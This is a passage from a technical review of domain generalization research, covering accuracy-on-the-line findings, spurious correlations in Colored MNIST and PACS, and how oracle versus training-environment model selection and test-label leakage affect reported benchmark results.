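In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied this relationship by training more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, with different architectures, training set sizes and hyperparameters. They plotted each model's accuracy on data from a new distribution against its accuracy on fresh data from the training distribution. Before fitting a line, they rescaled both axes with the probit function (the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution), because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and a straight trend would otherwise bend near the top.

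The points fell close to a line in most cases. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a later imitation of it | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a later imitation of it | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
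| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Cameras at other locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras at other locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The line usually lies below the diagonal, so models lose accuracy on the new data. But the loss is predictable, and the model with the higher accuracy on test data from the original distribution is nearly always more accurate on the new data too. Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line but not off it.

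If the features that predict the label in a benchmark's training environments also tend to help in its hidden environment, training-environment validation picks good models, and ordinary training (ERM), which optimizes for accuracy in the training environments, is hard to beat. A method that discards such a feature loses accuracy in both the training and hidden environments, even if the feature is spurious, meaning that its relation to the label could change in some other environment.

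The pattern has exceptions. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. The pattern also failed on CIFAR-10 pictures with added random noise. Miller and colleagues leave open whether raising accuracy on the training distribution is the only or even the best way to raise it on new data.

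They did not test PACS. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, later trained 2,804 networks on its photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested them on its sketches. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.81 (an $R^2$ of about 0.66), which is a clear upward trend but much looser than most of those in the table.

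On Terra Incognita, with one of the four locations hidden, they found a correlation of 0.89. This seems hard to reconcile with the 6.9 points that ERM lost under ordinary validation on the same dataset, but the two studies probably compared different ranges of models. In a collection of thousands, from old networks trained from scratch to large pretrained ones, the trend mostly reflects the difference between weak and strong networks. DomainBed chose among 20 versions of one pretrained ResNet-50. Their validation scores were probably close together, so the scatter around the line mattered more than its slope.

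### When a spurious feature still pays

Accuracy on the line can hold even when spurious features are present and their reliability has changed. Colored MNIST makes this easy to calculate. Take a network that reads shape perfectly and, when shape and colour point to different labels, follows colour in a share $q$ of the cases. Let $c$ be the colour agreement in the hidden environment. In percent, with the usual training environments,

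$$\text{validation} = 75 + 10\,q, \qquad \text{test} = 75 + (100\,c - 75)\,q.$$

More reliance on colour always raises the validation score. Whether it raises or lowers the test score depends on $c$:

| Colour agreement in the hidden environment | Shape rule, test accuracy | Colour rule, test accuracy | Does validation pick the better rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75 | 90 | Yes |
| 80% | 75 | 80 | Yes |
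| 75% | 75 | 75 | No difference |
| 60% | 75 | 60 | No |
| 10% (the standard test) | 75 | 10 | No |

When colour agrees with the label 80% of the time, it is less reliable than in the pooled training data, where it agrees 85% of the time. But a network that follows colour is still more accurate than one that recognises shape perfectly. An experimenter who tested on that environment would conclude that invariance methods don't work. The test penalises the use of colour only if the change is large enough to make colour less reliable than shape.

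*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) makes this objection to the field's benchmarks in general. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of distribution to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. They call a benchmark misspecified if it lacks such harmful changes, because it then cannot test for this reliance as researchers intend. Stanford HAI's article about this research, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), describes misspecified benchmarks as those where models that use every correlation in the training data still generalise well.

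Salaudeen and colleagues then examined leading datasets, including image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, a suite built from real applications. Most showed accuracy on the line, which they take as a sign of misspecification. They also applied the test to two million comments from news sites and found that spurious correlations are a concern in text too. They list the few datasets that qualify and suggest that designers look for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which changes many correlations at once.

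The article gives a medical example of a correlation that such a benchmark should break. A network trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to detect chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. It would score well on a test set in which most patients with a collapsed lung already have a tube, but worse on one made up of untreated patients.

The argument is a strong criticism of what people infer from PACS. If spurious features would have helped on the sketches anyway, a tie between ERM and IRM there is little evidence of whether IRM removes them. But the correlation is weaker evidence, because it depends on which models the researchers train as well as on the dataset. Suppose every network ignored colour and the networks differed only in how well they read digits. Their accuracies in the training and reversed environments of Colored MNIST would then rise together,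 even though the reversed environment is a demanding test. Accuracy on the line therefore suggests misspecification only if the models differ enough in how much they use the spurious feature.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels together with nuisance features, which carry no useful signal, can also be enough to reverse the trend and make the two accuracies negatively correlated. For a linear classifier, the paper proves a lower bound on the error in the new environment. Spurious features can also reverse the trend by keeping a model from learning more complex ones. Colored MNIST has a quarter of its labels flipped and an easy spurious feature. PACS was built with neither, which may partly explain why results on the two datasets agree so little.

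### Reversed trends inside a dataset

An upward trend over a whole test environment could still hide images on which the better networks do worse. The 2025 study that measured the correlation on PACS looked for such images with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train a large and varied collection of networks on the training environments.
2. Record which images in the hidden environment each network classifies correctly.
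3. For a chosen number of images $S$, search for the subset on which accuracy correlates most negatively with accuracy in the training environments.
4. Measure the correlation on that subset again with networks that played no part in the search.

Trying every subset is impossible, so the search gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The table lists the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, and the shares are calculated from the counts.

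| Dataset | Images or texts in the hidden environment | Largest subset with a reversed trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

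For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all images from the hidden hospital system but −0.60 over the selected 77%. The networks that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. On Terra Incognita, the correlation was −0.77 over a subset of 1,000 images.

Salaudeen and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, so a smaller sample does not produce the reversal. On the images that networks misclassified most often, the correlation was near zero, so the selected images are not just the hardest ones. The conclusions also held when the search and the check used networks from different architecture families, although the strength of the correlations changed.

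PACS has the smallest reversed subset. One can choose 60% of the sketches so that the correlation is about zero, but on larger subsets it soon becomes strongly positive. Label errors could also explain the reversed trend in the 250 sketches, and these checks do not fully rule them out. When an image has the wrong label, a good network will name the true object and be marked wrong, while a poor network will sometimes match the recorded label by accident. Mislabelled sketches would therefore show a reversed trend without any spurious feature. Label errors could contribute to a reversed subset that makes up 6% of PACS, though they could hardly account for one that makes up 77% of a set of X-rays.

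Nobody has identified what the selected sketches have in common. The researchers asked language and vision models to describe the difference, and the answers for PACS included extreme weather and wide-angle shots, which make little sense for line drawings. They do not consider these descriptions reliable, and note that networks may rely on features that people cannot see or name.

### Is average accuracy the wrong thing to measure?

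One reply to both papers is that a correlation that still holds in new environments is not spurious, at least for the purpose at hand. Salaudeen and colleagues mention this view and attribute it to Wenzel and colleagues. For example, someone classifying satellite images wants to know how well a model will do on next year's images. If a building's surroundings have helped identify it every year so far, there is little reason to ignore them. Stanford HAI likewise describes an ideal setting in which all the training correlations still hold and machine learning does well by default.

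The datasets are then good tests of a common kind of change, in which the pictures look different but most of the features that predicted the label still predict it. Miller and colleagues found the trend in satellite and wildlife data that resemble real uses. This reply is weaker for PACS because, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark, anyone who needed to classify cartoons would simply label a few. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as more useful problems.

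Salaudeen and colleagues answer that average accuracy can make a harmful correlation look harmless. If gender and occupation are correlated in both the training and test data of a recommendation system, relying on that correlation raises average accuracy but gives worse results to people who don't fit the pattern. Both positions describe the results correctly. A developer with one known use and no special concern for subgroups can reasonably go by the average, but a researcher who claims that a method discards unstable features needs a test in which keeping those features hurts performance.

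*Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs* (2025) argues that researchers have reported the tie mainly on datasets with covariate shift. Under posterior drift, where the probability of the label given the input changes between environments, ERM does better if it receives information about the environment with each input. ARM's results on the two easier splits of Colored MNIST fit this account. DomainBed's pooled ERM does not receive this information, so its strength on PACS does not carry over to problems where the meaning of a feature depends on the environment.

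### Later methods that score above ERM

Several later methods beat ERM on PACS or Terra Incognita. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, SWAD scored 2.6 points above ERM on PACS with the same pretrained ResNet-50. SWAD averages the network's weights over part of the training run and chooses that part using held-back images from the training environments, so it needs no test labels. ERM's 85.5% also comes from training-environment validation, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. But SWAD has no invariance penalty, so its lead comes from better general training and doesn't support the idea that comparing environments helps.

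Leaderboards show even higher scores, but their entries differ in network as well as method. HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita* lists a single average accuracy for each entry and no selection rule. MIRO combined with SWAD scores 52.9% there with a ResNet-50 and 64.3% with a RegNetY-16GF, a much larger network. The method is the same in both entries, so the 11.4-point difference does not come from it. Comparing entries that use the same network is more informative. On the RegNetY, a method called GMDG scores 60.7% without SWAD and 65% with it.

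Small leads over ERM may disappear when the methods are run again. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists DomainBed's scores for ERM and CORAL, with models chosen by training-environment validation, next to scores from its own runs of the same methods.

| Method | OfficeHome, DomainBed | OfficeHome, rerun | Terra Incognita, DomainBed | Terra Incognita, rerun |
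|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 67.1 ± 0.3 | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 49.0 ± 0.8 |
| CORAL | 68.7 ± 0.3 | 67.3 ± 0.2 | 47.6 ± 1.0 | 41.6 ± 1.1 |
| CORAL's lead | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −7.4 |

CORAL's clearest advantage in DomainBed's results, on OfficeHome, almost vanished in the rerun. Its advantage on Terra Incognita became a large deficit, and the error bars are too small to explain that change, so something in the set-up must have differed. A paper that copied ERM's 46.1% from DomainBed instead of rerunning ERM would add 2.9 points to its own method's apparent lead over ERM, three times CORAL's average lead in DomainBed.

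The largest recent gain over ERM is on Colored MNIST. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* trains a classifier on top of a fixed pretrained network against the worst case in a family of plausible test distributions. With training-environment validation, it reports 76% accuracy in the reversed environment, where ERM, IRM, V-REx and CORAL score around 10%. Validation would have selected a configuration that relied on colour if the search had contained a good one, so the worst-case training presumably prevented all of them from relying on it. The paper describes its results on PACS and OfficeHome only as competitive. If ordinary correlations mostly carry over to the hidden style, as the trend on the sketches suggests, worst-case training would help little there.

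## Is it legitimate to tune on the test environment?

An oracle score estimates the accuracy someone could get by training a fixed number of networks and choosing among them with labelled examples from the new environment. A score under training-environment validation estimates what someone without those labels would get from the same search. Tuning on the test environment is legitimate if the claim is about users who have such labels, but the score is misleading if readers apply it to users who don't. Neither score shows the best a method could do, because even oracle selection is limited to the configurations the experimenter tried.

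### The case for looking

Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) report their main DomainBed results in *Moment Alignment* under oracle selection. They argue that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from the target environment, and that one cannot expect to choose a model for a different distribution using a validation set from the training distribution. They credit the second point to Ramé and colleagues, who introduced Fishr in 2022, and to Teney and colleagues.

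Their Colored MNIST results add another reason. Under training-environment validation, the nine methods in their largest comparison all averaged between 51.4% and 52.2% over the three splits. Under oracle selection, the averages ranged from 53.5% to 66.1%. A researcher who wants to know whether a training objective can make a network rely less on colour learns almost nothing from the first set of scores.

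The argument about distributions is too strong, however. The same model can be the better one on two different distributions, and this is roughly what happens on most of DomainBed's photographs and drawings. For the four methods in Chen and colleagues' main DomainBed table, oracle selection raised accuracy on PACS by only 0.5 to 1.1 points and slightly lowered it on VLCS. HGP, a related method that they ran separately, gained 2.3 points on PACS and 0.7 on VLCS.

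The argument about deployment is stronger, but it depends on how many labelled examples the practitioner has. When sketches are the hidden style in PACS, DomainBed's oracle uses about 786 labelled sketches, whereas a quick check before deployment might use 20 or 100. That is enough to choose between candidates that differ as much as the colour rule and the shape rule do in the reversed environment of Colored MNIST, where a practitioner with ten labelled images would pick the better rule more than 99 times in 100. But 20 or 100 examples are far too few to separate networks whose accuracies differ by one percentage point.

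Someone with target labels can also do more than choose between trained networks. Ten labelled images from the reversed environment would suggest that the colour rule is nearly always wrong there, and reversing its answers would give 90% accuracy, 15 points above the best possible accuracy for a predictor that ignores colour. On other datasets, the user could add the labelled examples to the training set. If a method needs target labels for tuning, a fair comparison would include ordinary training that uses the same labels.

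### How much luck adds

Suppose $n$ configurations are equally good on average, but the true accuracy of the resulting networks in the test environment varies from run to run, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Random starting weights and the order of the training images are enough to cause such variation. The best of the $n$ networks then exceeds the average by

$$c_n\,\sigma, \qquad c_5 \approx 1.16, \quad c_{20} \approx 1.87, \quad c_{100} \approx 2.51.$$

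If 20 configurations are equally good and the accuracy of the trained networks varies only by chance between training runs, with a standard deviation of one point, an oracle that ranked the networks perfectly would pick one about 1.9 points above the average. A user who trained again with the winning hyperparameters would expect only average accuracy.

A real oracle ranks the networks on a limited number of labelled images, which adds measurement noise. If $\tau$ is the standard error of each measured accuracy, and the errors are independent between networks, then

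$$\text{true gain} = \frac{c_n\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}, \qquad \text{apparent gain} = c_n\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

The apparent gain is the selected network's accuracy minus the average accuracy of all the networks, both measured on the images used for selection. The table applies the formulas to 20 networks with an average accuracy of 80%. All gains are in percentage points.

| Labelled target images | True gain, $\sigma = 1$ | Apparent gain, $\sigma = 1$ | True gain, $\sigma = 5$ |
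|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 16.8 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| 786 (PACS sketches in DomainBed) | 1.1 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| Unlimited | 1.9 | 1.9 | 9.3 |

DomainBed selects a network on 20% of the hidden environment and reports its accuracy on the other 80%. This removes the difference between the apparent gain and the true gain, about 2.2 points in the third row. It leaves the 1.1-point true gain in place because both parts come from the same environment. A network that happens to suit sketches will do well on the sketches used for selection and on those used for reporting. (The networks are also tested on the same images, so some of the measurement noise cancels and the true gain is probably somewhat larger than 1.1 points.)

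The reported accuracy is a fair estimate for that particular network, but it does not show what accuracy a user without target labels could expect.

Repeating the study does not remove the gain either. DomainBed selects a separate winner in each of its three repetitions, so averaging their scores does not cancel the luck in each selection. In the example with perfect ranking, the standard error over three repetitions would be about 0.3 points, so the error bar would not reveal the 1.9-point advantage.

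ERM gains 1.2 points on PACS from oracle selection. Chance alone could produce a gain that large if the networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of about one point, but DomainBed's summary tables do not include this spread.

*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* provides some evidence that the spread can be large. It plots risk in the training environments against risk in the hidden one for networks saved during PACS training. Among networks with the same training-environment risk, hidden-environment risk varied by about 0.2 within a single hidden style, or 20 percentage points if risk means the error rate. Those networks came from different configurations and stages of training, so chance is only one source of the variation.

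### What the ban on early stopping does

Under oracle selection, DomainBed considers only the last checkpoint of each run. If each of 20 runs saved ten checkpoints with independent accuracies, an experimenter could choose among 200 networks instead of 20, and the expected gain at $\sigma = 1$ would rise from 1.9 to 2.7 points. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the real increase would be smaller.

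The ban on early stopping matters more on Colored MNIST. An untrained network scores about 50% in the reversed environment, and its accuracy falls towards 10% as it learns colour. An experimenter who could stop at the best test accuracy could therefore report about 50% for ERM by keeping a network that had learned nothing. With the ban, ERM's oracle score in DomainBed was 28.7%.

The restriction can also make oracle selection look worse than training-environment validation. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with the +90% environment hidden, ERM scored 72.2% under training-environment validation and 68.1% under oracle selection. A plausible explanation is that some networks had begun to memorise flipped labels by the end of training, and only training-environment validation could select an earlier checkpoint.

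### Methods with more settings gain more

Tuning on the test environment can make comparisons between methods unfair because some methods gain more from it than others. When the ranking is perfect, the gain is proportional to $\sigma$, the spread in accuracy between configurations. When the ranking is noisy, the gain grows even faster with $\sigma$. Suppose two methods have the same average accuracy, but $\sigma$ is 0.5 points for one and 1.5 for the other. With 20 configurations each, perfect oracle selection would make the second look 1.9 points better. Extra penalty weights, warm-up periods and other training tricks tend to increase $\sigma$, so an equal number of trials does not guarantee an equal advantage.

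Chen and colleagues report results under both rules, so the two can be compared. Their method, CMA, penalises differences between environments in the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the final layer. In a related experiment, they list three settings each for CMA and Fishr, which aligns the variance of gradients, and one for CORAL. ERM has no penalty to tune. Each table cell gives accuracy under training-environment validation, then under oracle selection.

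| Method | Penalty settings | Colored MNIST | PACS | Terra Incognita | Average of five datasets | Gain in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 51.7 / 54.5 | 79.5 / 80.2 | 34.5 / 36.5 | 68.1 / 69.2 | 1.1 |
| CORAL | 1 | 51.7 / 55.7 | 79.2 / 80.2 | 29.5 / 33.6 | 67.0 / 68.7 | 1.7 |
| Fishr | 3 | 52.2 / 62.0 | 81.0 / 81.5 | 34.2 / 37.3 | 68.6 / 71.2 | 2.6 |
| CMA | 3 | 51.4 / 62.5 | 80.5 / 81.6 | 34.0 / 38.4 | 68.3 / 71.5 | 3.2 |

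CMA's lead over ERM is 0.2 points under ordinary validation and 2.3 under oracle selection. The gain from oracle selection rises with the number of settings, which is consistent with the argument, but four methods are not much evidence. Without Colored MNIST, ERM gains 0.6 points and the others gain between 0.9 and 1.3, with CORAL ahead of Fishr.

The Colored MNIST gains could also mean that the penalties reduce reliance on colour, as intended, but that ordinary validation rejects the networks in which they succeed. Even so, CMA's oracle score in the reversed environment was 44.3%, below the 50% that always giving the same answer would get. This is not apparent from its average of 62.5% over the three splits.

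The number of configurations matters too. DomainBed prescribes 20 per search, but Chen and colleagues tried five because they had limited time and computing resources, and even that required 1,260 training runs. They argue that the limit is fair because it applies to every method. By the formula above, though, moving from 20 configurations to five lowers a method's score by about $0.7\,\sigma$, so methods with a wider spread lose more. With 20 configurations, the Colored MNIST averages in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) are 57.8% for ERM and 68.8% for Fishr, which are 3.3 and 6.8 points above the scores in the table. Chen and colleagues also fixed the batch size, so the number of configurations may not explain the whole difference.

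### How NICO++ reduces the room for leakage

How much an experimenter gains by tuning on the test environment can depend partly on the dataset. In *NICO++* (CVPR 2023), Zhang, He and colleagues argue that choosing hyperparameters with target data makes comparisons unfair, especially when test accuracy varies a lot with hyperparameters unrelated to the method under study. They suspect that inconsistent relations between images and labels cause some of this variation by making training less stable.

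They therefore measure two properties of a dataset. Covariate shift is the difference between the distributions of inputs in two environments. Concept shift measures how much the labelling rules differ. With a loss that counts errors, it is the share of inputs that the two rules label differently. This share can depend on which environment supplies the inputs, so they define both a minimum and a maximum. For any classifier $h$, under conditions on the loss and on the set of classifiers, they prove that

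$$\varepsilon_{\text{test}}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + M_{\text{cov}} + M^{\min}_{\text{cpt}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the expected loss, $M_{\text{cov}}$ the covariate shift and $M^{\min}_{\text{cpt}}$ the smaller measure of concept shift. They conclude that a good benchmark should have large covariate shift, which makes it difficult, and small concept shift, which keeps it solvable.

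NICO++ contains more than 230,000 photographs in 80 categories. Ten conditions, such as grass, water and dim light, occur in every category, and each category has ten further conditions of its own. An image entered the dataset only if two annotators agreed on both its category and its condition. Zhang and colleagues estimate that NICO++ has the lowest concept shift and the highest covariate shift of the nine datasets they compared, which include PACS. They report that leaked test information improves results less on NICO++.

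They also recommend testing each trained model on several environments instead of one, which reduces the role of luck. If a network's luck is independent across three test environments, the standard deviation of its average falls by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, so the gain from picking the luckiest network falls to 58% of what it was. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues on part of NICO++, tuning on the test environments gained 57% as much when three of them shared hyperparameters as when each had its own. The gain shrank as expected, but the close match in size could be chance, since this is a single comparison.

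A dataset with low concept shift leaves less to gain from test labels, partly because it omits the cases where choosing the right model matters most. Colored MNIST includes such cases. Between a training environment with 90% colour agreement and the reversed environment, concept shift is 1, the maximum, because the most probable label differs for every combination of digit group and colour. This makes Colored MNIST a poor benchmark by the standard of NICO++, but the reversal also allows it to expose reliance on colour.

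### Test labels that enter indirectly

A paper can benefit from test labels without running an oracle search. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Hemati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses leave-one-environment-out validation for its main DomainBed table. For Colored MNIST, it instead follows the design of the 2019 IRM experiment and reuses its settings, including a penalty weight that jumps from 1 to about 91,257 at step 190. According to Kamath and colleagues, the IRM team had used accuracy in the reversed test environment to choose its network.

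With these settings, Hutchinson, one of Hemati and colleagues' methods, scored 74.0% in the reversed environment. They call this near-optimal because the ceiling is 75%. But Hutchinson's accuracy in the training environments was only 61.7%. If that figure also holds for fresh images, the two scores imply an accuracy of about 59% on images whose colour agrees with the label and 76% on images whose colour disagrees. A network that read shape perfectly and ignored colour would score 75% on both. This network apparently made some use of colour, in the opposite direction to the one it saw in training.

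Such a network would score about 61% in a new environment with 90% colour agreement. Overcorrection raises accuracy in the reversed environment, so an experimenter who tunes on that environment alone cannot tell whether a gain comes from overcorrection or from better reading of shapes.

Choosing the range of a hyperparameter search can also leak information about the test environment. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* states that nobody observed target labels during model selection. But it also reports accuracy in the reversed environment for different values of one setting, the transplant dimension, and says its headline scores came from small to moderate values. If those accuracies guided the choice of values, test labels influenced the result. The influence would probably have been small, because accuracy was nearly constant up to a value of 113 out of 128 and collapsed only above that.

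### What recent papers report

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 show how much reporting varies. They are only a sample, so they cannot show how common each practice is. The last column gives each paper's PACS score, with ERM's score from the same table in brackets.

| Paper | Rule behind headline scores | Configurations | Rule stated beside the scores? | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Oracle | 5 | Yes, in the caption | 81.6 (80.2) |
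| Do and colleagues | Oracle | 20 | No, in the main text | 88.4 (86.7) |
| *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* | Training environments | 20 | Yes, in the caption | 84.6 (85.5) |

The methods' PACS scores in the last two rows of the table differ by 3.8 points. ERM's score differs by 1.2 points between those rows because of the selection rule, so about a third of the gap probably has nothing to do with the methods. Chen and colleagues' scores are lower because they used a different network, a small vision transformer, with which ERM also scores only 80.2%.

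The headline result for POGM, a method by Do and colleagues, also omits its performance without oracle selection. POGM combines the updates from the separate training environments into one that agrees with all of them while staying close to ERM's update. Under oracle selection, it averages 71.7% over the seven DomainBed datasets, against 68.7% for ERM. The paper reports scores under both selection rules only for later experiments, which hold one setting fixed at a time. In the version with the best average under training-environment validation, POGM scored 70.5% with the oracle and 66.9% without it. ERM's averages in DomainBed are 68.7% and 66.6%, so POGM's lead falls from 1.8 points to 0.3 for a user who has no labels from the new environment.

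## Can a model be chosen well without the test environment?

Without labels from the test environment, an experimenter can set aside another environment for selection, train networks on the remaining ones, and keep the network with the highest accuracy on the selection environment. The test environment is used only for the final evaluation. WILDS, the benchmark suite that Koh and colleagues built from real applications, works this way. In Camelyon17, its collection of tissue images, the training data come from three hospitals, the selection data from a fourth and the test data from a fifth. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) lists comparable splits for two other WILDS datasets. PovertyMap, in which models estimate wealth from satellite images, has 13 African countries for training, five for selection and five for testing. FMoW, in which models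 identify types of building and land use, has satellite images from 2002–2013 for training, 2013–2016 for selection and 2016–2018 for testing.

This approach needs only one training run per configuration, whereas leave-one-environment-out validation needs several. However, this approach leaves one fewer environment for training. If sketches were the test environment in PACS and cartoons were used for validation, the network would train only on photographs and paintings.

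### When a validation environment picks shape

Suppose colour agrees with the label in a share $v$ of the Colored MNIST validation images. A rule that uses only colour then scores $v$, and a perfect shape rule scores 75%, so selection picks the shape rule exactly when $v$ is below 75%. The same threshold applies to networks that read every digit correctly but follow colour on some images where colour and shape disagree.

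The table also includes the 2019 IRM network. Its accuracies are inferred from its published scores and are about 72% on images whose colour agrees with the label and 66% on images whose colour disagrees. The last column gives the number of validation images needed for the gap between the colour rule and the perfect shape rule to equal two standard errors.

| Colour agreement in the validation environment | Colour rule | Perfect shape rule | IRM network of 2019 | Images needed |
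|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 75 | 70.5 | 560 |
| 70% | 70 | 75 | 70.0 | 640 |
| 60% | 60 | 75 | 69.5 | 80 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 69.0 | 30 |

If we choose a model using an environment where colour matches the label 80% of the time, we will choose the colour rule, and more images only make that choice more certain. At 70%, we would choose the perfect shape rule over the colour rule, but we could not separate the real IRM network from the colour rule. At 50%, where colour carries no information about the label, about 30 images are enough to prefer the perfect shape rule.

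The test environment matters too. The two rules rank in the same order on validation and test data only if colour matches the label more than 75% of the time in both, or less than 75% of the time in both.

Validation data from a new hospital or a later year helps with choosing a model only if the correlation that fails in the test environment also fails in that data. In Camelyon17, the fifth hospital was chosen for testing because its images looked the most distinctive, so the fourth, used for validation, probably differs less from the training hospitals. In the study by Miller and colleagues, models' accuracy on FMoW's later satellite images is strongly correlated with their accuracy on images from the training period, which suggests that validation on data pooled from the training environments would choose well for FMoW.

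### A purple validation set and a green test set

An experiment with coloured digits shows that using an extra environment to choose models can miss good ones even when colour does not predict the label. In *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*, Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell 3s from 5s. The digits were mostly red in one training environment and blue in the other, purple in the validation environment and green in the test environment.

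The researchers first trained their networks on unlabelled images by contrastive learning, which gives two altered copies of one image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. They then trained a linear classifier to recognise the digits from only 69 labelled examples. The two proposed methods push the representations of images from the same environment further apart, so that they record less about the environment. Each method has two settings to choose, and the researchers tried 40 combinations, averaging the results for each over five random seeds.

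| Method | Combination | Validation accuracy (purple) | Test accuracy (green) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-weighted negatives | Chosen by validation | 92.3 | 80.7 |
| Domain-weighted negatives | Best in the test environment | 91.9 | 88.3 |
| Domain-weighted pairs | Chosen by validation | 94.8 | 81.9 |
| Domain-weighted pairs | Best in the test environment | 91.4 | 88.1 |

For the first method, the chosen combination scored 0.4 points higher in validation than one that did 7.6 points better in the test environment. The 0.4-point difference could easily be chance. Some of the 7.6-point gap is also luck, because the other combination had the best of 40 test scores. But nine of the 40 combinations did better than the chosen one in the test environment for the first method, and eight did for the second.

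The colours probably explain this, because purple combines the red and blue channels already used in the training digits, while green uses a channel that is mostly dark in training. Validation still identified the worst settings, which scored about 50% in both environments. Lewis and colleagues suggest trying a different validation measure or different groups of validation images.

### Calibration across the training environments

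Other rules still use the usual validation images, but to look for signs that a model's predictions mean different things in different environments. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. If it gives each of a group of patients a 90% chance of being ill, 90% of them should be ill. Wald and colleagues argue that a model is suspect if 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another.

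Their selection rule has two steps. The experimenter first discards every model whose validation accuracy is below a chosen threshold, then keeps the one with the lowest calibration error, averaged over the training environments. To measure this error in environment $e$, they sort the predictions into ten bins by confidence and calculate

$$\mathrm{ECE}_e = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

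where $n_b$ is the number of images in bin $b$ and $n$ the total. The table applies the measure to ideal predictors on the standard Colored MNIST, with probabilities fitted to the pooled training data.

| Predictor | Validation accuracy | Average calibration error | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 85 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Colour and shape together | 85 | 4.3 | 10 |
| Shape alone | 75 | 0 | 75 |
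| 50% for every image | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The selection rule picks the shape model if the threshold is above 50% and no higher than 75%. A threshold of 80% would exclude the shape model, and a threshold of 50% would allow a useless model that always makes the same prediction. An experimenter who sees validation accuracies of 85% must therefore be willing to give up ten percentage points of accuracy without knowing that a quarter of the labels are wrong.

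Ordinary overconfidence can also distort the ranking. A network that identifies shape perfectly but assigns 95% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of 20 points, four times that of the colour rule. Recalibrating every candidate on the pooled validation images before comparing them would mostly fix this.

Calibration reveals an error that the IRMv1 penalty does not detect. In the two-bit problem of Kamath and colleagues, with 10% label noise, a predictor that depends on colour can have an IRMv1 penalty of zero. Wald and colleagues show that, in this problem, only the shape rule and a constant predictor are calibrated in both training environments. They also prove that calibration in every training environment implies invariance in IRM's exact sense, and that any invariant binary classifier can be calibrated by changing its output values, without raising its squared error.

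The selection rule is closely linked to IRM, so it fails where exact IRM fails. For example, label noise might be 25% in one training environment and 15% in the other, while colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in both. The colour rule is then perfectly calibrated and the shape rule is off by five points in each environment, so the selection rule picks colour.

To test the measure, Wald and colleagues trained 300 networks on Colored MNIST, 100 each with ERM, IRM and their own calibration penalty. The correlation between average calibration error and test accuracy was −0.92, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. This is good evidence that calibration error distinguishes networks that rely on colour from those that don't, but it doesn't show how accurate the network with the lowest calibration error was.

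A related rule, from H. Ye, Xie and colleagues (a different group from the one behind OoD-Bench), selects models with high validation accuracy whose features vary little between environments, according to *Towards Optimization and Model Selection for Domain Generalization* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2022). In Colored MNIST, the share of red images among those labelled 1 differs by ten points between the training environments, while the mix of digits is the same. A model that uses colour also has validation accuracy ten points higher than one that uses shape. If the rule subtracted the difference between environments from accuracy, the two models would tie, so the choice would depend on how heavily the experimenter weights variation. Lu and colleagues object that the right balance between accuracy and variation is hard to find, and that the variation is hard to compute exactly.

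### Rebalancing the validation images

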